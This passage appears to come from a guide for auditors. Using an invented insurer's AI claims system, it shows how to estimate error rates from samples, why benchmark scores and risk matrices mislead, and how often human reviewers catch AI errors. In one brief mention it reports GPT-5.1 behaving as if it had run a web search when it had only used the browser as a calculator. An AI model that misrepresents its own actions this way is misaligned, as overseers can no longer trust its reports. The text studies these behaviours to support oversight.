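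Picking the product with the best score also distorts the estimate of its error rate, because when scores are close, the top scorer has usually had some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured this effect by repeatedly splitting benchmarks into random halves, picking the leading model on one half and scoring it again on the other. The leader's score dropped by about 3.2 points on one set of language tasks but by only 0.2 on a set of telecom customer-service tasks. A buyer can avoid this by choosing a product on one batch of claims and measuring its error rate on another.

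Expert judgment is a weak source for everyday error rates, but it may be the only source for an event that has never happened. It helps to ask several people separately for low, likely and high figures, and to record their reasons so that someone can check them against a later sample. The AI system's own estimate deserves little weight. All 14 models in *OWE-Bench* overestimated their own scores, by 21 points on average, and their 80% confidence ranges contained the real score only 55% of the time.

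### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

The models in *InsClaimBench* made the right decision on whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims. It would mean very little to apply the remaining 20% or so to the insurer's 50,000 claims and report 10,000 wrong decisions a year.

The benchmark's mix of cases differs from the insurer's. One model, Kimi K2.6, was right on 87% of auto claims and 70% of medical ones, so a different mix would have changed its overall score. About nine in ten of the benchmark's files are variants in which the researchers altered a fact to reverse one of the judgments, which makes them harder than an ordinary claims queue. The benchmark also counts wrong payments in the customer's favor, which the insurer tracks separately. But real files contain missing and contradictory evidence, which the researchers warn their synthetic files do not capture. The live error rate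 could therefore be lower or higher than the benchmark's. The 0.5% that the insurer finds below was chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, and a real system may not do as well.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared language models' benchmark scores with the results people got when using them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the group without them.

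The team also scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Those scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Part of the reason was that people left out information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely. The insurer's claims also begin with a customer's own account. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones would probably score higher on the exam questions, but the study doesn't show whether people would get better results with them.

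Similar gaps appear in other fields. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced a coding benchmark's detailed problem statements with the sparser requests that real users write, and the agents' success rate fell by 6.4 points on average. The models' ranking also changed, so a buyer can't safely rely on leaderboard order. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful, though a collection of documented cases can't show how common this is overall.

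Replaying an organization's own recent cases gives a better forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations from one model's period of use, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred in the replies and compared those rates with the rates after release. Their data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

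When the live rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its forecasts of the rate were usually within a factor of two to five. At that accuracy, a forecast of 250 errors for the insurer could mean anything from 50 to 1,250. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of a fault per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The team traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, so an insurer that replays old claims should use the same prompts, document reader and connected tools as in production.

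These are OpenAI's results about its own method, and other AI models did the counting. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model predicted the rates about as well overall as the replay did. So after a minor update, the last measured rate is a reasonable first guess until a new sample is ready. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often changed more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, which is a good reason to draw 50 claims every month rather than 600 in June.

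### What a sample of 600 can show

Suppose the 600 re-decided claims contain 3 serious errors. That is a rate of 0.5%, or 250 serious errors a year. Another random 600 might have contained one error or seven, so the insurer also needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

The calculation is easiest for a sample with no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one random claim is free of serious error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* claims all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

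(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 600 claims, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. Even if the adjusters had found no serious errors, the insurer could not have ruled out 250 a year.

When the sample contains errors, a larger number replaces the 3. The last two columns show the upper bound for the insurer's 50,000 claims.

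| Serious errors found | Number to divide by *n* | Errors a year still possible, sample of 600 | Errors a year still possible, sample of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 390 | 160 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 520 | 210 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 640 | 260 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 870 | 350 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1,400 | 560 |

For the insurer's 3 errors in 600, the one-sided upper bound is close to 1.3%, or about 640 errors a year. If the insurer repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the upper bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate. A matching lower bound is about 70 errors a year. The report to the board should give both bounds along with the estimate of 250, because readers could mistake 250 alone for an actual count.

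The insurer's risk tolerance is 100 serious errors a year, or 0.2% of its claims. To show that the system stays within that limit without help from reviewers, the insurer would need a sample of 1,500 claims with no serious errors. If the sample contained 3 serious errors, it would need to include nearly 3,900 claims. If a manager offers 50 cases with no serious errors as proof that the system is safe, those cases show only that the serious error rate is probably below 6%.

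The arithmetic depends on a random sample. If the claims department picks the files, or leaves out those with missing attachments, the bound applies only to files like those in the sample. The errors must also be independent, and they aren't when a bad update causes hundreds in the same week.

### Rare and expensive claims

A simple random sample contains few of the claims that matter most. Suppose 5,000 of the insurer's 50,000 claims are for more than $10,000. A random sample of 600 will include about 60 of them, and even if all 60 are clean, the error rate among large claims could still be 5%.

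Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the claims into groups and drawing a set number from each. The insurer could spend the same 600 reviews like this:

| Group | Claims a year | Reviewed | Serious errors found | Estimated errors a year | Average loss | Estimated loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 100 | $14,000 | $1.4 million |
| $10,000 or less | 45,000 | 300 | 1 (0.33%) | 150 | $4,000 | $0.6 million |
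| All claims | 50,000 | 600 | 7 | 250 | $8,000 | $2.0 million |

The total is the same as before, but the insurer now knows that a tenth of its claims probably accounts for 70% of the loss. An overall accuracy figure would hide this, because it counts wrongly refusing a $300 claim the same as wrongly refusing a $40,000 one. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI benchmarks, which generally count wrong answers without measuring how bad each one is.

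The team has to weight each group by its real size before adding up the errors. Large claims make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the business, so the unweighted rate of seven errors in 600 reviews (1.2%, or more than 580 errors a year) overstates the total. Stratifying also makes the estimate for smaller claims less precise than it would have been in a simple random sample. With one error in 300 smaller claims, a rate of almost 1.6% is still possible, or about 700 errors a year.

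The insurer might also group claims by features other than size, such as whether they depend on the water-damage exclusion or include handwritten documents. For even rarer failures, sampling live cases is impractical. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million of them. They suggest oversampling risky cases and correcting for it afterwards, as in the table, but warn that this still misses faults that old cases can't trigger.

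### When experts disagree about the right answer

Two experienced adjusters can read the same file and reach different decisions. In *InsClaimBench*, four claims experts worked in two pairs, without seeing the reference answers or the models' output. The experts in each pair agreed with each other on about 91% of the individual rule judgments. These were yes-or-no questions about complete files with the policy rules attached, so agreement on real claims could be lower.

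Disagreement on that scale can make an error rate of 0.5% hard to measure. If the adjuster who re-decides the claims is wrong on just 1% of them, the sample of 600 will produce about 6 false alarms, compared with about 3 real errors. When an adjuster disagrees with the system, a second adjuster should therefore judge which decision is right, without knowing which was the system's. If the second adjuster sides with neither, or can't decide, the file should go to a small panel that writes down its reasons.

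This procedure checks only the files on which the first adjuster and the system disagreed. Both may have made the same mistake on a file, so the second adjuster should also re-decide some of the files on which they agreed.

Some files will stay unsettled because the policy wording is ambiguous. The insurer should count these separately and report the error rate with and without them. With 3 clear errors and 6 unsettled files, the estimate ranges from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 250 to 750 errors a year. In that case, the insurer would gain more by clarifying its claims manual than by reviewing another 600 files. Several unsettled files about the same clause are also a finding, because customers with identical damage may be getting different answers depending on who or what decides.

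### A single fault that causes a thousand errors

The estimate of 250 a year covers ordinary errors, which occur one at a time. In the scenario where an update makes the system misread the water-damage clause, one common-cause failure produces 1,000 wrong refusals. Those would be 2% of the year's claims, so a sample spread over the year would contain about 12 of them. The insurer found 3 serious errors in total, so the event almost certainly didn't happen in the year it sampled, but the sample doesn't indicate whether it will happen next year.

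The insurer assumes a 5% chance a year of a common-cause failure. Ordinary errors cost an expected 250 × $8,000 = $2 million a year, and the common-cause failure adds 5% × $8 million = $0.4 million. That addition is much smaller than the loss in a year when the failure happens, when the insurer and its customers lose $8 million on top of the usual $2 million. The risk register should therefore show this scenario on a separate line, with its own likelihood and cost.

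The 5% is hard to defend with data. If the vendor has sent 12 updates and none caused such a fault, an exact version of the clean-sample calculation still allows a chance as high as 22% per update. Updates to other systems have brought new faults. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that they knew of in ChatGPT across the releases they studied, and it doesn't show how often an update would cost an insurer $8 million.

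So the insurer should show what happens under other assumptions. At 2% a year, the scenario adds $160,000 to the expected loss, and at 20% it adds $1.6 million. The time to detection is just as important, and the insurer can influence it. If someone stops the system after one week instead of five, the cost of the incident falls to $1.6 million. In COSO's case of the tool that extracted termination clauses, the results got worse after a vendor updated the software that reads scanned text. A quarterly check revealed the problem, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours, but a fault can go unnoticed for almost three months between such checks.

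### Combining likelihood and harm

Many risk teams would now place these risks on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and harm. Suppose the insurer's likelihood levels are 1 (under 1% a year), 2 (1% to 10%), 3 (over 10% to 50%), 4 (over 50% to 90%) and 5 (over 90%). The insurer multiplies the likelihood level by the level on its harm scale.

The misread clause has a 5% likelihood (level 2) and would cost $8 million (level 5), so it scores 10. A software fault that pays some contractors twice has a 12% likelihood (level 3) and would cost $60,000 (level 4), so it scores 12. The matrix therefore ranks the software fault higher, even though the misread clause has an expected loss of $400,000 a year, more than 50 times the software fault's $7,200.

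In a 2008 mathematical analysis, Tony Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives more examples, including one from Cox about fuel leaks.

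Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when likelihood falls as harm rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his mathematics, calls such a matrix "worse than useless". AI decisions often fit this pattern, with many small errors and a few disasters. Most of these risks get middling scores, and their order depends on which side of a category boundary each figure falls.

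Talbot (2023) defends matrices in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, arguing that many critics blame the tool for the way people have misused it. In another post, Talbot points out that Cox himself wanted matrices "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments" rather than abandoned. This is a fair reading of Cox, but careful use doesn't prevent every error. The insurer's matrix had written numerical levels and still ranked two risks in the wrong order.

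A matrix is still a quick way to show a board 30 risks on one page and start a discussion about the highest-rated ones. The insurer can keep it for that purpose, print the expected loss and the bad-year loss beside each risk, and stop using the matrix scores to set priorities or budgets.

Expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by cost, ranks the two risks correctly and is simple enough to check by hand. The insurer can also add $2 million and $0.4 million to get $2.4 million a year for both risks. But almost no year would actually cost $2.4 million. Most would cost less, and a year with the misread clause would cost about $10 million.

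A simulation shows that spread. A spreadsheet can do it with one row for each imaginary year:

1. Draw an error rate from the range that the sample allows.
2. Multiply it by 50,000 claims and by $8,000 to get the ordinary loss.
3. Draw a random number that makes the misread clause happen in 5% of the rows, and add $8 million to those.
4. Repeat for 10,000 rows and count how many exceed each amount.

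The result depends on the range in the first step. The middle column of the table assumes an average error rate of 0.5%. The more cautious right-hand column assumes an average of 0.67%, with a 5% chance that the rate is above the 1.3% upper bound.

| Loss in one year | Chance of exceeding it, average rate 0.5% | Chance of exceeding it, average rate 0.67% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 82% | 94% |
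| $3 million | 21% | 38% |
| $5 million | 7% | 11% |
| $10 million | 2% | 3% |

If a board has decided that a loss above $5 million should occur no more than once in 20 years, the system fails that test in both columns. In the middle column, most of the 7% chance comes from the misread clause; without it, the chance would be about 2%. Catching bad updates sooner would therefore do more to prevent the worst years than reducing ordinary errors would. The table also shows how much the estimate depends on a sample with only 3 errors. Running a simulation to get more decimal places would not make the estimate more reliable.

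### When numbers are worth the effort

As a rule, the insurer should do a more detailed calculation only if the result could change a decision. For drafting outcome letters, where most errors cause a few extra phone calls, a written harm level and a rough likelihood are enough. When serious errors are common enough to turn up in a sample of several hundred, as with refusals, the insurer should calculate the expected loss and its upper bound. It should run a simulation when a single cause could cost more than all the errors in a normal year, or when the board has set a limit on the loss in a bad year.

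Auditors can use the same rule to decide when to stop sampling. Suppose the head of claims disputes the estimate of 250 and asks for another 600 re-decided claims. At best, the new sample would contain no serious errors, making the total 3 in 1,200. The estimate would then fall to 125 a year, with an upper bound of about 320, still above the tolerance of 100. No result from the new sample could show that the system meets the tolerance without human review, so those 400 hours would be better used to find out how many of the errors the adjusters catch.

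## How many AI errors human reviewers catch

The invented insurer estimated from its sample that its system makes about 250 serious errors a year, but its risk tolerance is 100. If adjusters review every claim, they must catch at least 60% of those errors to meet the tolerance, or more than 84% if the true number is near the upper bound of 640. The insurer needs a rough idea of how many errors reviewers catch before it can sensibly decide whether to rely on human review, and in what form.

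Reviewers can also introduce errors. About 49,750 of the system's decisions each year contain no serious error. If adjusters wrongly override 0.3% of those, they create about 150 new errors, as many as they remove at a catch rate of 60%. If the new errors do as much harm as the old ones, the insurer has paid for 50,000 reviews without reducing the total harm. So the wrong-override rate, the share of correct decisions that reviewers change into incorrect ones, needs measuring as well.

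Plans for human review often rest on an assumed catch rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance program. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. In the simulation, reviewing only the flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and 21 if they correct all of them. Unlike many business cases, the paper states its assumption and tests it, but the simulation can't show which rate is right.

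### Professionals checking AI advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI, while the others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

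| What the radiologist saw | AI diagnoses that were wrong | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists rejected | Correct diagnoses that radiologists changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 35% (top of the list) | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 70% | 6–9% |

Where the table gives a range, the rate varies with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. The last column is a wrong-override rate. The column before it is only an upper limit on the catch rate, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

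We can use the published averages to make a tighter estimate for the group that saw step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was right in 16 of that group's 20 cases, and the radiologists kept at least 90.8% of those diagnoses, or about 14.5. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so this group averaged fewer than 16 correct answers. It must therefore have corrected fewer than 1.5 of the 4 wrong diagnoses, a catch rate below 40%. The gap between rejecting and correcting should be smaller for an insurer's accept-or-refuse decisions, where overturning a wrong refusal gives the right answer, but it could be just as large for repair estimates.

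The same group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the radiologists who had no AI. The experts therefore did better with AI, but they also made the AI's answers worse on average. For a system that already decides claims by itself, the relevant comparison is between the AI alone and the AI with human reviewers.

A smaller trial tested how physicians' diagnoses were affected by errors that researchers had planted in ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the planned design, in which physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results for 44 physicians. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the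 six cases. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did equally well on its three unaltered cases, it was right on about 62% of the altered ones. The adjusted difference between the groups gives an estimate of about 54%. Both estimates may overstate how often the physicians caught the AI's errors, because they were free to ignore the AI, and some may have reached the right answer without ever looking at the planted error.

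In an older experiment with mammograms, reviewers caught a much smaller share of AI errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time. The AI was simulated, but the initial run of correct suggestions resembles an office's experience with a new tool that performs well for its first few months.

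### Reviewers who override too much

Experienced staff can also make the opposite mistake. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes it in full. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that took both into account. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

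Participants chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Although they often ignored the AI, its bias still affected their choices. Participants followed the generic AI, which strongly favored men, as readily as the fair one. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women, while those without AI somewhat favored women.

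The researchers didn't mark individual recommendations as right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch. It does undermine a common piece of audit evidence, the override rate, which management may present as proof that reviewers think for themselves. If the insurer's adjusters override 15% of the system's decisions, those could be correct decisions, and the adjusters could still be accepting the system's mistakes in the rest.

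Reviewers' confidence is also poor evidence of how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The share of defects they found varied substantially from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. An insurer that installed such a display and then surveyed its adjusters would probably conclude that it worked, even if their accuracy had not improved.

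### Studies that found less automation bias

Some experiments report milder results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people assessing pathology images, found that AI improved performance overall and that automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. This figure is narrower than a miss rate because it covers only errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the AI. An adjuster who would have misread the water-damage clause anyway shows no automation bias when she approves the AI's wrong refusal of a claim, but the customer still goes unpaid. Auditors therefore can't infer from the 7% figure that reviewers catch 93% of AI errors.

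The choice of participants also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully, on unfamiliar questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts doing their own kind of task still showed automation bias, it was much weaker. This is a fair reason to doubt that the older laboratory results apply to claims adjusters. It is a weaker reason to doubt the results for the radiologists and physicians above, who were doing something close to their jobs, although on written cases with no patient waiting.

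Field evidence is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in clinics where some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers could barely tell those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors who hadn't received one, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

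### What earlier reviews found

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review set out the standard account of automation bias, based largely on research into aviation and the monitoring of machines. They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes this research and notes that people are most likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. Later work extended the finding to medical decision support and then to language models.

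*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake: errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. An adjuster makes an error of commission by accepting the AI's label "gradual damage" for a burst pipe, and an error of omission by not looking for a surveyor's report that the AI's summary left out. The medical experiments above mostly concern wrong advice that reviewers can see, so their results may overstate how many errors an insurer's reviewers would catch when working from summaries.

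In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as claims review does.

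Later trials with language models have mostly fitted this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several of them. In one, run in late 2023, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they didn't reliably beat the model. A 2026 trial found that doctors improved with AI help but didn't show that they did better than the AI alone.

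These comparisons use average accuracy, which can fall even when review prevents serious errors. For example, if adjusters change 100 correct decisions into slightly wrong payments and stop 50 wrongful refusals of large claims, the total number of errors rises by 50 even though there are 50 fewer serious ones. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer automatically improves decisions, but an organization has to count its own serious errors to know whether review reduces them.

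### When errors are rare

In every experiment above where the share of wrong advice is known, at least 20% of the advice was wrong. The insurer's rate is 0.5%. At that rate, an adjuster who reviews 30 claims a day would encounter a serious error about once every seven working days. She would need about four weeks to encounter three, the number the physicians in Pakistan encountered in 75 minutes.

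Reviewers might miss a larger share of AI errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up the search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

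Both habits could easily develop in a claims office. After 150 correct refusals in a row, an adjuster has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and she may stop reading at the second page. But a baggage screener has seconds to spot an object that could be anywhere in an image, while an adjuster reads documents in a known order, can follow a checklist, and often has a specific question to answer, such as when the pipe burst. Adjusters probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but Wolfe's results can't be used to estimate how much larger.

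Reviewers also have an economic reason to check less when errors are rare. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every line saves time only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. In a test that used an AI model instead of human reviewers, the model checked more when the researchers told it errors were more common, although not in the exact pattern the theory predicts. The temptation to check less may be greater for an adjuster, because she does the extra work while the customer suffers the consequences of a missed error.

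Cases from professional practice show that qualified people do miss errors in documents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who cited nonexistent court cases nor the trial court that relied on them in its order had noticed they were fake. It also cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented content and 3.45% left something out, rates that a person checking one summary at a time could easily overlook. These examples don't establish that people miss errors because the errors are rare, since a lawyer who never looks up citations will miss fake ones however common they are.

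During a common-cause failure, when the insurer's system is misreading the water-damage clause, it decides roughly one claim in five wrongly. That is close to the error rates in the experiments, and an adjuster would see about six such refusals a day, all with the same odd reason. She might catch these more often than isolated errors, or she might conclude that the company had changed its policy on leaks. The insurer should estimate the two catch rates separately, since a reviewer who catches one kind of error may miss the other.

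### What has raised catch rates

**Explanations** have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In the radiology experiment, when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists wrongly overrode it less often than when it gave only a diagnosis, and they rejected wrong advice about as often. A ranked list of five possibilities led them to accept most of the wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked.

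*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these results. The research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For the burst-pipe claim, a useful explanation would quote the exclusion and link to the plumber's report and the photograph, so the adjuster could compare them in a minute. A well-written paragraph about why the damage "appears gradual" would give her no evidence to check. Neither explanation would help her notice a document the system never read.

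**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** also reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. But people who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* found improvements over conventional resources whether the AI's answer came before or after the person's own judgment. For the insurer, the main obstacle is time. An adjuster needs 40 minutes to decide a claim independently, and doing that for every claim would remove most of the reason for having the AI.

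There is less evidence for **training** than its popularity suggests. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Professional experience seems to help more. The very experienced mammogram readers caught over twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, though they still missed more than half. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found much less automation bias among the more advanced residents, but the size of that difference is very uncertain with so few participants.

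**Warnings about individual cases** look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The method also works only if the other models detect the error. If they all misread the same clause, the adjuster would see a green light on a wrong refusal and might check it even less.

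**Accountability** is harder to assess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors. But the hiring and lending professionals did no better with the AI than without it, even though they had money at stake. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Holding an adjuster responsible for errors may accomplish little if nobody tells her which decisions were errors, or if she believes the company wants fewer payments.

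**Lighter caseloads** could plausibly help, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, possibly because the study recorded too few instances to detect a change. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger, as people moved closer to the AI's wrong answer. The effort of making a correction may matter as much as the time available. In a labeling experiment with 2,784 people, described in the safety report, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. At the insurer, agreeing with the AI might take one click, while disagreeing might require a written justification and a supervisor's signature. Shortening the override form would cost less than hiring more adjusters, though it could also increase wrong overrides.

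### Where people add something

A reviewer has the clearest advantage when she has information that the system lacks. An adjuster can phone the customer and learn that the pipe burst on the night of a hard frost, or recognize a contractor who describes all water damage as "long-standing". HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined credit lending and concluded that it needs human judgment, particularly in ambiguous cases. The article in The Parliament Magazine is mostly critical of human oversight, but it mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

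This fits the meta-analysis, in which human-AI combinations did best when people were already better than the AI. Having information the AI lacks is one of the few lasting reasons people might be better. If the adjuster sees the same file as the system, her advantage depends on reading it better, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

But professionals can overestimate what they know. The hiring and lending staff told interviewers that they could judge individual cases and personal qualities better than an algorithm. In the experiment, where they had only the information the AI had, most would have earned more by deferring to it. They may still be right about real applicants, whom they could meet and question, so the insurer should ask for examples. If adjusters say they learn things on phone calls that aren't in the file, the auditor can pull 50 overrides and count how many relied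 on a fact from outside the file, and how many of those were right.

### Using published rates in an audit

The insurer's head of claims may propose a catch rate of 90% for the risk register because the adjusters are experienced. An auditor can reject that as unsupported, since experienced professionals in several of these experiments caught a far smaller share of errors. But the auditor has no better basis for 45%, which comes from very experienced radiologists reading mammograms with a simulated AI. The table applies three of the published results to the insurer's errors to show how much the choice of catch rate matters.

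| Catch rate borrowed from | Rate | Errors left if the system makes 250 | Errors left if it makes 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 20% | 200 | 512 |
| Very experienced mammogram readers | 45% | 138 | 352 |
| Physicians in Pakistan (estimate) | 62% | 95 | 243 |

If the AI makes 250 serious errors a year, the last rate in the table would keep the insurer within its tolerance of 100 errors, while the first would leave it well above. The table also leaves out cases where adjusters override a correct decision, and its figures depend on adjusters catching errors as often when one claim in 200 is wrong as doctors did when one case in two or three was. Only a test with the insurer's own adjusters, claims and screens, such as placing known errors in their queue, can narrow the range. Until then, the insurer's register should continue to show 250 serious errors a year.

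## Deciding whether human review is needed and in what form

Before the insurer tests how well its adjusters catch errors, it has to decide which of the system's decisions they will check, and when. The choice depends on whether the law requires human review, whether the risk is above tolerance without it, whether a reviewer could spot the error in time, and whether another control would work better. The legal question comes first because a favorable cost calculation doesn't excuse breaking the law. The insurer's figures are still illustrative.

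### Does the law require a person?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing an $18,000 claim almost certainly has such an effect. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, but in those two cases the company must still let the person obtain human intervention. A company can involve a human reviewer in the decision itself, or rely on an exception and provide a reviewer on request.

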